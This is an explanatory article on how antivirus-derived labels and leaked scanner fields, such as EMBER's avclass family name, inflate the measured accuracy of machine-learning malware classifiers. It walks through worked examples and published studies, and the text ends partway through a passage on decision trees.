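# Shortcut learning from antivirus-derived labels in malware classifiers

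## How antivirus verdicts became the labels for malware classifiers

A malware classifier is a program that predicts whether a computer file is malicious or benign. Developers build most of them with machine learning. They give an algorithm a large collection of files, each labeled malicious or benign according to what they believe it to be, and the algorithm finds patterns that separate the two groups. In most large collections, the labels come from commercial antivirus scanners because people cannot inspect files fast enough.

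A malware classifier trained on labels from antivirus verdicts can learn the wrong thing if its input features include other output from the same scanners, such as the name they gave the file or the number of scanners that flagged it. The classifier can then score very well by relying on that output, so its score is weak evidence of how it would perform on files that no scanner has yet analyzed. The machine learning terms for this problem are shortcut learning and target leakage. How they apply here depends on how files are turned into data and how scanner verdicts are turned into labels.

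### Files, features and scores

A classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of a file written as numbers. Software can read static features without running the file. For Windows programs, these features come mostly from the Portable Executable (PE) format, the basis of the public dataset described in *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018). A PE file opens with headers that give details such as the type of machine the program needs and the size of its code. Sections of code and data follow, and an import table lists the functions the program uses from Windows libraries. Other static features, such as how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, do not depend on the format. One record printed in *EMBER* describes a file of 33,334 bytes with 41 imported functions and no digital signature. The classifier has to infer from the combination of such features whether the file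 is harmful, because none of them shows this alone.

Once each file is represented as a row of numbers, software can measure the distance between any two files. The simplest classifier based on distance gives a file the most common label among its nearest neighbours, which are the files closest to it under a chosen distance measure. *Network-based Analysis and Classification of Malware using Behavioral Artifacts Ordering* (2019) applies this classifier to malware.

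Developers split their labelled files into a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how well it works. Suppose the test set has 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files, and the classifier flags 950 of the malicious files and 10 of the benign ones. Its recall, or detection rate, is the share of malicious files it flags (95%). Its false positive rate is the share of benign files it flags (1%). Its accuracy is the share of all files it classifies correctly (1,940 of 2,000, or 97%). Most classifiers produce a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a file counts as malicious. ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn malicious file scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect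 ordering gives 1.

Each of these figures compares predictions with labels. If the labels are antivirus verdicts, 97% accuracy means the classifier agrees with the antivirus scanners on 97% of samples, and the share it classifies correctly may be different.

### Why people do not label the files

Deciding whether a program is malicious takes even a trained analyst a long time, as Anderson and Roth note, whereas almost anyone can label a photograph of a cat. *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) gives an average of ten hours for the full analysis of a previously unseen sample. At that rate, the 800,000 labelled files in EMBER's first edition would have taken eight million hours, or roughly 4,000 working years. An analyst can often reach a verdict without a full analysis, so this estimate is somewhat high, but even a tenth of it would be 400 working years.

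Joyce and colleagues tried to approximate hand labelling at scale. They went through thousands of public threat reports, published over five years by 14 security organisations, and kept only files that an expert had analysed in detail and named clearly. The resulting 3,095 Windows files were the largest public collection with expert family labels at the time, but they are still far too few to train the kind of classifier that companies deploy.

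### From one scanner to seventy

Researchers have used antivirus scanners to label training data for about as long as they have applied machine learning to Windows malware. In *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (2001), Schultz, Eskin and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,266 Windows and MS-DOS programs, which an updated McAfee scanner had labelled as malicious (3,265) or benign (1,001). Their features, still familiar today, were the libraries and functions that a program calls, the readable strings inside it and short sequences of its bytes. Their best method detected 97.76% of the malicious test files, more than double the rate of a method based on signatures, the byte strings that traditional scanners use to recognise known malware.

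Schultz and colleagues also wanted to compare their classifiers with ordinary antivirus software on new malware. But the McAfee scanner had supplied their labels, so they had to assume that it already held a signature for every malicious file in the collection and would have scored perfectly. They instead wrote their own signature generator and let it use only the training files. Giving the classifiers the McAfee verdict as a feature would likewise have made the experiment meaningless, because that verdict was the label they had to predict.

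A single scanner misses some malware, and VirusTotal made it easy to consult many. The Spanish company Hispasec launched this web service in 2004 with a handful of scanners, and Google bought it in 2012, according to *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2018). Over 70 scanners and blocklisting services now inspect submissions, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. When a user uploads a file, VirusTotal passes on what each product reports. It does not declare an app malicious or benign, as *Maat* (2020) points out, so a researcher who wants one label per file has to derive it from dozens of verdicts.

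Researchers usually use a threshold label, which marks a file as malicious if at least *t* scanners detect it. They choose *t* themselves and have never agreed on a value. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, by Zhu, Shi and colleagues, surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Fifty of them set *t* at one, nine chose a value from two to four, and fifteen chose five or more. Some of the others required a percentage of the scanners, and ten relied on a hand-picked group. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) reports instead that most papers use two to four and only a few use one, but it bases this on about a dozen citations, while Zhu and colleagues made a systematic count. For Android apps, *MH-1M* (2025) recommends a threshold of four, based on its own experiments. Zhu and colleagues found that any threshold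 from two to fifteen worked reasonably well, as long as the benign files did not use obfuscation, which disguises a program's code.

When eight scanners flag a file, their verdicts may not be independent. VirusTotal shares results with the companies whose scanners it runs, which use them to improve their products. Zhu and colleagues found groups of scanners whose verdicts were closely correlated. Verdicts also change over time, which affects how researchers should date their labels.

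### One scan report, step by step

Suppose 72 scanners receive a hypothetical file, invoice.exe. One times out and another cannot handle the file type; VirusTotal's *Reports* lists both as outcomes without a verdict. Of the remaining 70 scanners, 62 report "undetected". The other eight each return a detection name, a string in which the vendor records details of its choosing, such as the platform, the kind of malware, the family, a variant letter, and sometimes a rule number.

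| Scanner | Detection name | Tokens AVClass keeps | After merging aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trojan.Sirefef.Gen.4 | sirefef | zeroaccess |
| B | Trojan.Sirefef.Gen.4 | none (copy of A) | none |
| C | Win32/ZeroAccess.B | zeroaccess | zeroaccess |
| D | Trojan.ZAccess!8f3c21da | zaccess, 8f3c21da | zeroaccess, 8f3c21da |
| E | W32.Sirefef-KD | sirefef | zeroaccess |
| F | Generic.Malware.Suspicious | none | none |
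| G | Worm.Vobfus.C | vobfus | vobfus |
| H | W32/Changeup.worm | changeup | vobfus |

Of the 70 scanners, 8 detected invoice.exe. The file is labeled malicious if the threshold is one or four detections, but benign if it is ten. Anderson and Roth kept only clear cases. They labeled a file benign if no scanner detected it and malicious if more than 40 did, so invoice.exe would get neither label.

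A malware family, as Joyce and colleagues define it, is a set of malicious files that derive from common source code. Antivirus vendors disagree about family names, and a person cannot reconcile millions of reports by hand. *AVCLASS*, by Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues, introduced an open tool in 2016 that does this automatically, and *AndroTruth* (2025) still calls the tool the de facto standard.

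AVClass first removes exact duplicates from the labels that antivirus scanners give a sample. Vendors format their labels so differently that two identical ones almost always mean one scanner copied the other, so AVClass counts the label only once. It then trims the endings of some vendors' labels and splits every label into tokens at each character that is not a letter or digit. It converts the tokens to lower case, strips digits from their ends and discards any shorter than four characters, which removes "Win32", "Gen" and the variant letters.

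Next it removes generic tokens, which don't identify the family. Sebastián and colleagues built the list of these tokens automatically from files whose families they already knew. The list includes any token that appeared in the names of more than eight families and was not itself a family name. This step removes words like "trojan" and "worm", which leaves no tokens from scanner F.

Merging aliases takes a little arithmetic. For two tokens *a* and *b*, AVClass computes

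alias(*a*, *b*) = (number of files whose detection names contain both *a* and *b*) / (number of files whose detection names contain *a*).

If the result exceeds 0.94, and the pair has occurred together in more than 20 files, *a* counts as another name for *b*. Say "sirefef" appears in the reports of 1,000 files and "zeroaccess" appears in 960 of those same reports. The ratio is 0.96, so AVClass replaces "sirefef" with "zeroaccess". When the ratio passes in both directions, the rarer name gives way to the commoner one. (The counts here are invented, but "sirefef" and "zaccess" are on the tool's real list of aliases for zeroaccess, as "changeup" is for vobfus.)

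AVClass then discards any token that only one scanner uses, which removes the stray string from scanner D, and ranks the rest by how many scanners use them. Of the 70 scanners, four use "zeroaccess" and two use "vobfus". AVClass picks the most common name even without a majority, so the family label of invoice.exe is "zeroaccess".

Sebastián and colleagues tested AVClass on existing labelled datasets and reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, between 62.3 and 93.9 out of 100. Those scores measure whether AVClass groups files together as the reference datasets do, whatever name it gives the group. Joyce and colleagues checked the names against their expert labels and found 46.78% correct. A plain majority vote among antivirus products did better, at 62.10%. *AndroTruth* warns that a tool that only aggregates scanner output will pass on an error that several scanners share.

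In *AVCLASS2*, Sebastián and Caballero (2020) describe a second version of the tool, which recovers much of what the first one throws away. Many of the discarded words give useful information about a file even though they do not identify its family. AVClass2 sorts tags into four categories: family, class (worm, ransomware, downloader), behaviour (sending spam, stealing information) and file properties (operating system, programming language, packing software). Its default vocabulary has over 1,000 tags, 894 of them families. It also applies expansion rules, in which one tag implies another. For invoice.exe, the word "worm" in the names from G and H would become a class tag with two votes, and an expansion rule would add the behaviour tag "selfpropagate", since worms spread themselves by definition. In *AVMiner*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) ran both versions on one real file. AVClass returned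 only "hidelink". AVClass2 returned "hidelink" with seven votes, "html" with five, and six further tags with two each.

AVClass2 assigns a behaviour tag of this kind without running the file, though the tag can look like an observation of the file in action. Neither version needs a copy of the file. As *RawMal-TF* (2025) notes of AVClass, the detection names are enough, and anyone with the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) can often get those names from VirusTotal.

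### Two labels from one source

A scanner returns a detection name only when it flags a file, so AVClass can't make a family label for a file that no scanner flags. AVClass also needs two scanners to agree on a name, so every file with a family label has at least two detections. If the threshold for "malicious" is one or two detections, every file with a family label is also labeled malicious. With a threshold of four, a file with two or three detections can have a family label without being labeled malicious.

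Scanners often flag a file but give it only generic names. AVClass found no family for 19.2% of the 7.25 million malicious Windows files in the largest collection that Sebastián and colleagues processed. Chen and colleagues report a similar 21.8% on about two million files. A missing family name is therefore weaker evidence than a present one.

Whether a file has a family name is still a good deal of evidence about its label. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 malicious files, 81% of which have a family name, and 1,000 benign files that no scanner flagged. The rule "malicious if there is a family name, otherwise benign" would have a recall of 81%, a false positive rate of zero and an accuracy of 90.5%, without using any property of the files themselves. With the detection count as an input, the result would be perfect, because the threshold label depends only on whether the count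 reaches *t*.

The poor accuracy of family names makes them worse for studying families but does almost nothing to hide the malicious or benign label. A file that AVClass wrongly calls vobfus still has a family name, which shows that scanners flagged it.

### Shortcuts and target leakage

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions such as real use. In one example, an image classifier recognises cows well but fails when they are on a beach, because it had learned to rely largely on grass. Another classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and could guess fairly well whether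 a patient had pneumonia from that hospital's usual rate.

Ordinary testing does not expose shortcuts. Developers normally split one collection at random into training and test sets, so both contain the same regularities. If cows stand on grass in the training images, they do in the test images too. Geirhos and colleagues point out that such test data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, because both give the right answer. Telling them apart requires data that differ systematically from the training data. If a malware classifier takes a family name as one of its inputs, a random test set will contain family names too, so a test for the shortcut would need files that scanners have not yet judged.

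Leakage is a property of the data, regardless of the rule a model learns. Kaufman and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining* (2012), define it as the introduction of information about the target (the value to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". What counts as legitimate depends on the model's purpose. A tool that sorts files with existing scan reports may use those reports freely, and Sebastián and colleagues suggested AVClass output as an extra feature for systems that group known malware. A tool that has to judge previously unseen programs will have no detection names for them. If it had detection names during training and testing, its test score does not measure how well it will perform on those programs.

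"Leakage" can also mean that information passes from the test set into training. UCSB Library's *Data leakage* describes an example in which X-rays of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. Target leakage is narrower and means that the inputs contain information that encodes the target and would not be available when the model makes a real prediction.

A model can take a shortcut without any leakage. For example, grass is a legitimate part of a photograph, but an image classifier can give it too much weight. Including a malware family name in the inputs of a classifier meant for new files is target leakage regardless of how the model uses it, but how heavily a particular model relies on the name has to be measured.

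## Early measurements of inflated detection scores, 2010 to 2020

Antivirus labels can raise a classifier's score even if none of its inputs come from a scanner. Researchers may keep only the files that scanners agree on, and these may be easier to classify than the rest. They may also collect the labels long after the files appeared, and so train the classifier on verdicts that nobody had at the time.

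### Files on which scanners agree

In 2010, Li, Liu and colleagues suspected in *On Challenges in Evaluating Malware Clustering* that the choice of test files partly explained a very good published result. Bayer and colleagues had obtained the result with a clustering method, which sorts malware into groups of related files without seeing any labels. Researchers then compare the groups with known families. Bayer and colleagues had run six scanners on 14,212 malicious files and kept the 2,658 for which most of the scanners agreed on the family. On those files, their method reached a precision of 0.984 and a recall of 0.930. Precision here is the share of files that belong to the most common family in their group, and recall is the share that are in the group containing most of their family. The F-measure, also called the F1 score, was 0.956.

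More than four-fifths of the collection had dropped out, and Li and colleagues conjectured that the remaining files were the easy ones. They knew of no accepted way to test this directly, so they tried three plagiarism detectors, which teachers use to catch students who copy each other's programs. These tools were not designed to handle the ways malware authors disguise their code, so they should have done badly. Each compares the functions that two programs call while running. One, for example, lists every sequence of three consecutive system calls in each program, then divides the number of sequences the two programs share by the number that occur in either. The detectors scored F-measures of 0.943, 0.952 and 0.960, about as good as the specialised method.

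A second test gave evidence against the conjecture that agreement between scanners picks out easy files. Li and colleagues drew 5,121 files at random from VX Heavens, an online malware collection, and ended up with 1,114 whose family four scanners agreed on. If the conjecture were right, at least one method should have done well on these files, but the specialised method scored only 0.630, and the two plagiarism detectors that the team could run scored 0.613 and 0.609. The team had to record the programs' behaviour with a different tool, but that probably explains little of the drop, since both detectors still scored above 0.93 on the first dataset with the new tool. Li and colleagues concluded that their conjecture remained unresolved.

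Li and colleagues found another reason for the high scores. Two families made up 48.5% and 27% of the first dataset, while the largest family in the second made up 14%. When family sizes are uneven, a method is likely to score well by chance. For example, if seven of eight files belong to one family and the eighth to another, any division into groups of seven and one gives a precision and recall of at least 7/8. If each family has four files, 36 of the 70 ways to pick a group of four give only 4/8. When the researchers cut the two big families to 200 files each, the F-measure of the specialised method fell from 0.956 to 0.815.

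In *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, Raff and Nicholas (2020) question a popular rule for labeling files in malware detection. The rule labels a file malicious if more than 30% of scanners flag it and benign if none do, and discards everything in between. The discarded files include harmless programs that look suspicious and malware that most scanners miss. They argue that removing these files raises measured accuracy because only the easiest files remain, and leaves the classifier without examples near the border between the two classes. EMBER's first edition also excluded these intermediate files, and its creators admitted that this made the dataset easy.

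Raff and Nicholas do not measure the size of the effect, but a hypothetical example shows how large it could be. Suppose a classifier detects 98% of 800 malicious files that most scanners detect, and 60% of 200 that only a few detect. Its recall on all 1,000 is 90.4%. If the researcher drops the 200 files that only a few scanners detect, its measured recall rises to 98%.

Later work offers some evidence that files with few detections are harder to classify. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps spanning many years, includes plots that place apps with similar features close together. With a threshold of four to six detections, many malicious apps overlap with benign ones, and with a threshold of ten, the overlap shrinks. However, the apps with few detections may be malware that is hard to recognise, or some of them may be harmless apps that a few scanners flagged by mistake. Dropping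 them would make the test too easy in the first case and the labels more accurate in the second, and researchers cannot tell which applies from detection counts alone. *MalDICT* (2023) kept a behaviour or platform tag only if at least five uncorrelated antivirus products supported it, and warned that this might bias the selection.

The choice of labelling rule can greatly affect a detector's measured accuracy. In *Don't Pick the Cherry*, Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2019) tested a single detector for repackaged Android apps, which are altered copies of legitimate apps. They labelled the apps by three different rules, one of which dropped every app flagged by at least one scanner but fewer than half. The detector's accuracy varied from 0.72 to 0.99.

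### Labels from the future

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, measured the effect of training a classifier on labels that would not yet have been available in real use. VirusTotal gave them about 1% of the files that users submitted between January 2012 and June 2014, or 1.1 million distinct files. The classifier used features describing each file's contents and its behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated system for running suspect programs. It was based on logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. They first trained it on the first year's files. From January 2013, they retrained it every week on older files and tested it on the following week's.

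For the final labels, Miller and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least four of 32 scanners detected it. Among files scanned more than once, 29.6% gained five or more detections between the first and last scans, while only 0.25% lost five or more. Because scanners often detect malware late, the researchers asked VirusTotal to rescan every file with fewer than ten detections in February and March 2015, eight months after the collection ended. These later verdicts, which they call gold labels, were the best available evidence of whether each file was malicious.

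Miller and colleagues scored the classifier's predictions against the gold labels, the most accurate available, and compared three ways of choosing the training files and their labels. Cross-validation divides the files into training and test sets at random, ignoring time. An evaluation with temporally consistent samples, a precaution some earlier researchers had taken, requires every training file to be older than the test files but still trains on gold labels. Miller and colleagues added temporally consistent labels, which means that the training labels must also be older than the test files.

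To see why the extra condition matters, suppose someone uploads a new malicious program on 4 March 2013 and only one of the 32 scanners detects it. The threshold is four detections, so the program is labeled benign. The developer retrains the classifier on 11 March, and a slightly altered copy of the program appears two days later. By February 2015, 20 scanners detect the original, so its gold label is malicious.

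Now a researcher repeats the experiment in 2015. The original is older than the copy, so training on it keeps the samples temporally consistent. But the researcher gives the original its 2015 label. The simulated classifier of 11 March 2013 therefore learns that the original is malicious and easily recognises the copy. A real classifier on that date would have learned that programs like the original were harmless.

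*Maat* describes an Android app that a public dataset listed as benign because no scanner had flagged it when it was last analysed in 2013. When Salem and colleagues had it analysed again in 2018, 17 scanners flagged it as malicious.

Miller and colleagues obtained these detection rates:

| Training labels | Detection at a 0.5% false positive rate | Detection at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
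| Gold labels, random split | about 92% | 92% |
| Gold labels, files in time order | 91% | 92% |
| Gold labels one week after a file appears | not given | 84% |
| Gold labels four weeks after a file appears | not given | 80% |
| Only labels that existed at the time | 72% | 76% |

Putting only the files in time order made almost no difference, but putting the labels in time order as well cut detection from 91% to 72% at a 0.5% false positive rate.

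Part of this drop could come from out-of-date labels, because VirusTotal scanned a file when someone submitted it and did not rescan it on a fixed schedule. The one-week and four-week rows simulate regular rescans. At a 1% false positive rate, the gap between realistic labels and gold labels was 16 points. Releasing the gold labels after four weeks closed four of those points, and releasing them after one week closed eight. These figures are upper limits on what rescanning could achieve, because scanners may need much longer than a week or a month to detect some malware. Even rescanning after one week would therefore have left at least half of the gap.

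Correcting a few well-chosen labels worked better. Miller and colleagues simulated human analysts by revealing the gold labels of an average of 80 files a day, chosen from those that no scanner had flagged but the classifier scored as suspicious. Detection at a 0.5% false positive rate rose from 72% to 89%. To account for human error, they also simulated analysts who missed 10% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 5% of benign ones, and detection was 82%.

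The classifier's detection rate was much lower for new malware than for malware overall. The whole collection included 6,873 malicious files that no scanner detected when they first appeared. Users most need a classifier for these files, since the scanners offer no help. Even with the 80 daily reviews, the classifier caught only 42% of them at the same setting.

Miller and colleagues also noticed that their comparison of the classifier with the commercial scanners was circular, because each scanner's verdict counted towards the gold label. A scanner that wrongly flagged a harmless file made a malicious gold label more likely, so its mistake could count as a correct detection, which favoured the scanners in the comparison.

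Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, suggested cutting a detector off from all updates for several months, perhaps 100 days, and then testing it on files that have appeared since. This ensures that the detector cannot have learned from later verdicts. They calculated that the test needs about a million benign files to estimate the very low false positive rates that a usable product must have.

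Current datasets still make it easy to repeat the mistake. *EMBER2024* (2025) collected its scan results again at least 90 days after each file first appeared, to make the labels more accurate. If a researcher trains on one week's files and tests on the next week's, many of the training labels will be about three months newer than the test files. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) requires every training file to precede every test file. That rule alone would not have prevented the inflation that Miller and colleagues found, because they got their 91% with files already in that order.

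### Why removing an input would not help

The classifier in this experiment received no detection count or family name, but it did receive the output of some utilities from ClamAV and Symantec, which also supply scanners to VirusTotal. These utilities look for signs such as packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code. But Miller and colleagues found that the group of inputs containing this output had the least influence on the classifier's scores. The inputs were also the same in all three arrangements, so the fall from 91% to 72% must come from the training labels.

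Late labels add information about older files, which helps the classifier only if a test file resembles one of them. A family name among the inputs reveals the test file's own label, so it helps even if that file is unlike anything in the training set.

Late training labels are leakage in Kaufman and colleagues' broad sense, but not target leakage, which concerns the inputs. Deleting a column of scanner output would remove a leaked family name but would not fix late labels. To fix those, researchers have to record when they obtained each verdict and train only on verdicts that existed at the time. If files were selected by scanner agreement, the labels and inputs of the remaining files may be sound, so researchers have to put the disputed files back into the test and find reliable labels for them. A single dataset can have all of these problems.

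### How verdicts change and spread

Miller and colleagues had to rely on scans at irregular intervals. Zhu and colleagues later had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 Windows files daily for 13 months and tracked 65 scanners. Users had first submitted the files on 31 August 2018, and at least one scanner flagged about half of them that day.

The scanners' verdicts changed about 2.6 million times. More than two-thirds of these changes were glitches, in which a verdict changed and then reverted at the next scan. Most changes coincided with an update to the scanner, but in 15% of cases the same version of a scanner, with the same update date, returned different verdicts on consecutive days. Zhu and colleagues could not explain why.

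Of the files that no scanner flagged on the first day, 81% had at least one change of verdict later. How much this affects the label depends on the threshold. With a threshold of one, 41.6% of all files were labeled malicious on some days and benign on others. With a threshold of two, only 3.1% were, because one erratic scanner could no longer change the label. Labels were unstable again at very high thresholds, and 45% of files changed label at a threshold of 50.

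The 3.1% figure is compatible with the loss that Miller and colleagues measured if the few labels that change belong mostly to new malware, where a wrong label does the most harm. The large gain from 80 reviews a day suggests that they do. Zhu and colleagues did not train a classifier, so their data do not show how much detection would have fallen in 2018.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how far scanners agree with one another. In one group of six, including BitDefender, ESET-NOD32 and GData, any two scanners gave nearly identical sequences of verdicts on 98% of the files. A file that all six flag passes a threshold of four detections, but a researcher using that threshold may have little more than one independent opinion. They also counted how often one scanner changed its verdict within a week of another making the same change. AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure often followed many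 others. These four may have copied other scanners, or they may have reacted more slowly to the same outside information, such as a shared blacklist. Either way, a detection count that rises from five to 20 may reflect far fewer than 15 new analyses.

Scanners can also make the same mistakes. Zhu and colleagues took two harmless programs and used commercial tools to produce 80 versions with disguised code. About a quarter of the scanners flagged more than 70% of these versions, apparently because they treat disguised code as a sign of malware. A classifier trained on such verdicts could learn the same shortcut from the file's own features, without any leaked input. Its test score would not reveal the error, because the test labels would come from the same scanners. The experiment was small, and its malicious files all derived from four ransomware programs, so the exact percentages may not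 hold for other malware.

Few researchers had taken these changes into account. Of the 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 104 used a single snapshot of the scan results. Not all of these papers trained a classifier, but a classifier trained and tested on labels from one snapshot cannot be evaluated with the correction that Miller and colleagues proposed, which requires training labels older than the test files. A few researchers waited before collecting their labels, from ten days to more than two years. Waiting makes the labels more accurate, but training on them gives the classifier more knowledge from the future. One of the 115 papers used VirusTotal's detection rate as an input.

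## Datasets that store antivirus fields beside the features, 2018 to 2020

A classifier can take the label directly from scanner output only if someone includes that output among its inputs. From 2018, large public datasets began to store family names or detection counts in the same record as a file's features, which made it easy to include them by accident. The second edition of EMBER is the best-documented case, and readers can calculate from published counts how much its family field reveals about the label.

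### What an EMBER record contains

The security company Endgame released the first edition of EMBER in April 2018 and printed one complete record in its documentation. The record gives the file's hash, the month the file first appeared (December 2006) and a label of 0, for benign. Malicious files are labelled 1, and files with no known label are marked −1. The other eight entries hold the features: how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes are in different parts of the file, statistics about readable strings, general facts such as the file's size (3,101,705 bytes), headers, sections, imported functions and exported functions.

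The first edition stores no family name or detection count, so scanner verdicts enter it only through the label. Anderson and Roth labeled a file benign if it had no detections and malicious if it had more than 40. The gap between these thresholds made the dataset relatively "easy" to classify.

A learning algorithm needs the same number of columns for every file, but one program may import five functions and another 500. Anderson and Roth therefore supplied code that converts each record into 2,351 numbers. For imported functions, the code uses feature hashing, in which a fixed formula assigns each function name to one of 1,024 columns, so every program has the same 1,024 columns. All 2,351 numbers come from the eight groups of features.

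The second edition covers a million files: 400,000 malicious, 400,000 benign and 200,000 unlabelled. *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (Loi, Borile and Ucci, 2021) describes its records as having the first edition's general layout with a new field, "avclass". This field holds the family name that AVClass extracted from the file's VirusTotal report.

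The field is useful for training classifiers to recognise families. Loi and colleagues built a system that first decides whether a file is malicious, then predicts the type, family and behaviour of malicious files from their static features. For the later steps, they generated new tags with AVClass2, which had since been released. They used the tags only as prediction targets, so the tags caused no leakage.

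Endgame also changed how it chose the files. Phil Roth, one of EMBER's two creators, told the CAMLIS (2019) security conference that the aim was a test set that would be harder for machine learning to classify. Endgame removed the worst outliers and reduced the number of near-identical files. This seems to have worked, since the benchmark classifier's detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 93% in the first edition to 86.8% in the second, according to Loi and colleagues. The second edition also added a field that makes detection almost trivial without examining the program.

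The official code keeps that field out of the classifier's input. One function writes the numerical features and labels, and another writes the metadata, so a model trained on features loaded with the official function never receives a family name. Elastic, which Endgame joined in 2019, maintained the code until it archived the project in April 2026.

### How the family name becomes an input

The leak arises when researchers convert the records themselves. They may have good reason to do so, since feature hashing can put several function names in one column, which makes a model hard to interpret. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (Prasad and Chawla, 2026) describes such a conversion for the 2018 edition.

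They first drop the hashes, which identify a file without describing it, and flatten the nested parts of each record into a single row of columns. They count the entries in lists such as the imported functions, using a fixed vocabulary of 2,048 terms for each list. In categorical text fields, they give each category its own number. Their example of such a field is "avclass", where "zeroaccess" might become 17 and "vobfus" might become 204. Finally, they discard the original text. The finished table contains only numbers, so a column of family codes is hard to tell from a column of header values.

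Prasad and Chawla knew about the column of malware family names, and they trained one model with it and one without it to measure the difference. Someone who flattens the records without checking each field could include the column without noticing. Dropping the obvious identifiers would not remove it, because thousands of files can share a family name, so it does not look like an identifier.

Flattening can also add other hints about the label to the features. In *EMBERSim*, Corlătescu, Dinu and colleagues (2023) observe that 95% of the files in the second edition first appeared in 2018 and that the older ones are mostly benign. A column for the month would therefore help a model guess the labels of the older files. Removing the antivirus fields would not remove this hint, because it comes from how Endgame collected the files.

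Later datasets store more scanner output beside the features. SOREL-20M, which Sophos AI released in 2020 with about 20 million Windows programs, includes detection counts and behaviour tags. A record in EMBER2024 lists the file's family and the share of scanners that flagged the file.

### A classifier with one column

Corlătescu and colleagues wanted to add richer tags to the 2018 edition. They looked up its files on VirusTotal again, ran AVClass2 on the new reports, and counted how many files had the original family field, the new tags, both or neither. For the 800,000 labelled files, they found:

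| Original family field | New AVClass2 tags | Benign files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Missing | 378,792 | 2,542 |
| Missing | Present | 21,208 | 8,891 |
| Present | Missing | 0 | 6,264 |
| Present | Present | 0 | 382,303 |
| Total | | 400,000 | 400,000 |

The last two rows show that 388,567 malicious files have the original family field (6,264 + 382,303) and that no benign file has it. Corlătescu and colleagues did not score the rule "malicious if there is a family name, otherwise benign", but their counts are enough to do so:

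- precision = 388,567 / 388,567 = 100%
- recall = 388,567 / 400,000 = 97.1%
- accuracy = (388,567 + 400,000) / 800,000 = 98.6%

For comparison, the detector that Loi and colleagues trained on static features classified 96.9% of the 200,000 test files correctly. It wrongly flagged 3,136 benign files and missed 3,033 malicious ones. The accuracy of the one-column rule covers the training files as well as the test files. If the 11,433 malicious files without a family name are spread evenly over the dataset, the rule is also 98.6% accurate on the test files. If they are all in the test set, which is very unlikely, its accuracy there is 94.3%.

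The gap is wider at the low false positive rates that antivirus products need. The official benchmark detects 86.8% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the rule detects 97.1% over the whole dataset with no false positives.

Its perfect precision follows from how Endgame made the labels, since a file with no detections cannot get a family name. Excluding doubtful files also helps. A harmless program that five scanners flag by mistake might well get a family name, but it has too many detections for a benign label and too few for a malicious one. Such files may be among the 200,000 unlabelled ones, which seem to come evenly from all levels of detection. Of these 200,000, 96,433 have a family name, and the dataset alone does not show how many of them are malicious.

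The detection threshold probably also contributes to the high recall. Only 2.9% of the malicious files here lack a family name, compared with 19.2% in the largest collection that Sebastián and colleagues processed. A file that more than 40 scanners detect has dozens of detection names, which gives AVClass many more chances to find two that agree. The threshold that made the first edition easy for ordinary classifiers would therefore also make a leaked family field more informative. Corlătescu and colleagues checked the detection counts in the second edition and found them broadly consistent with the same threshold of 40.

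### The same rule with newer tags

The new tags give the rule slightly better recall and worse precision. They are present for 391,194 malicious files and 21,208 benign ones, which gives:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious if the original family field is present | 100% | 97.1% | 0% | 98.6% |
| Malicious if any new tag is present | 94.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% | 96.2% |

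These percentages are also calculated from the published counts. The 96.2% accuracy is close to the static detector's, although the new tags and the labels come from different scan reports.

The new tags came from more recent scans than the original field, so some files that no scanner had flagged in 2018 now had detections. AVClass2 also returns tags other than family names. Corlătescu and colleagues attribute the tagged benign files to adware and similar programs, on which vendors disagree. Some of the 21,208 may also be malware that the scanners recognised late, which Miller and colleagues had found to be common. The benign labels on those files would then be wrong, and the rule's true accuracy would be a little higher than 96.2%.

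Rerunning the scans therefore reduces label leakage but does not eliminate it. If a researcher left out the original field but added fresh AVClass2 tags, the model would still receive nearly all the information it needs to determine the label.

Corlătescu and colleagues could not tag 2,542 malicious files because VirusTotal had no further data on them, either in 2018 or later. Tags are missing from these files because of gaps in the records, regardless of how scanners classified them. Such gaps are rare enough that the absence of tags is still strong evidence that a file is benign. Among labelled files with neither kind of tag, 99.3% are benign. Corlătescu and colleagues also treat files without tags as benign in part of their evaluation.

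### How a decision tree finds the missing value

A model can learn the rule without anyone specifying it. The EMBER benchmark and the detector by Loi and colleagues are both built from decision trees, which learn this kind of rule almost immediately.

A decision tree sorts files with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the file larger than 50,000 bytes?" Each question compares one column with a cut-off and splits a group of files in two. The final groups are called leaves, and every file in a leaf gets the same prediction. To choose a question, the algorithm tries many columns and cut-offs and keeps the pair that best separates the labels.

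One common measure of separation is information gain, which is the fall in entropy after a split. If a share *p* of the files in a group is malicious, the group's entropy in bits is

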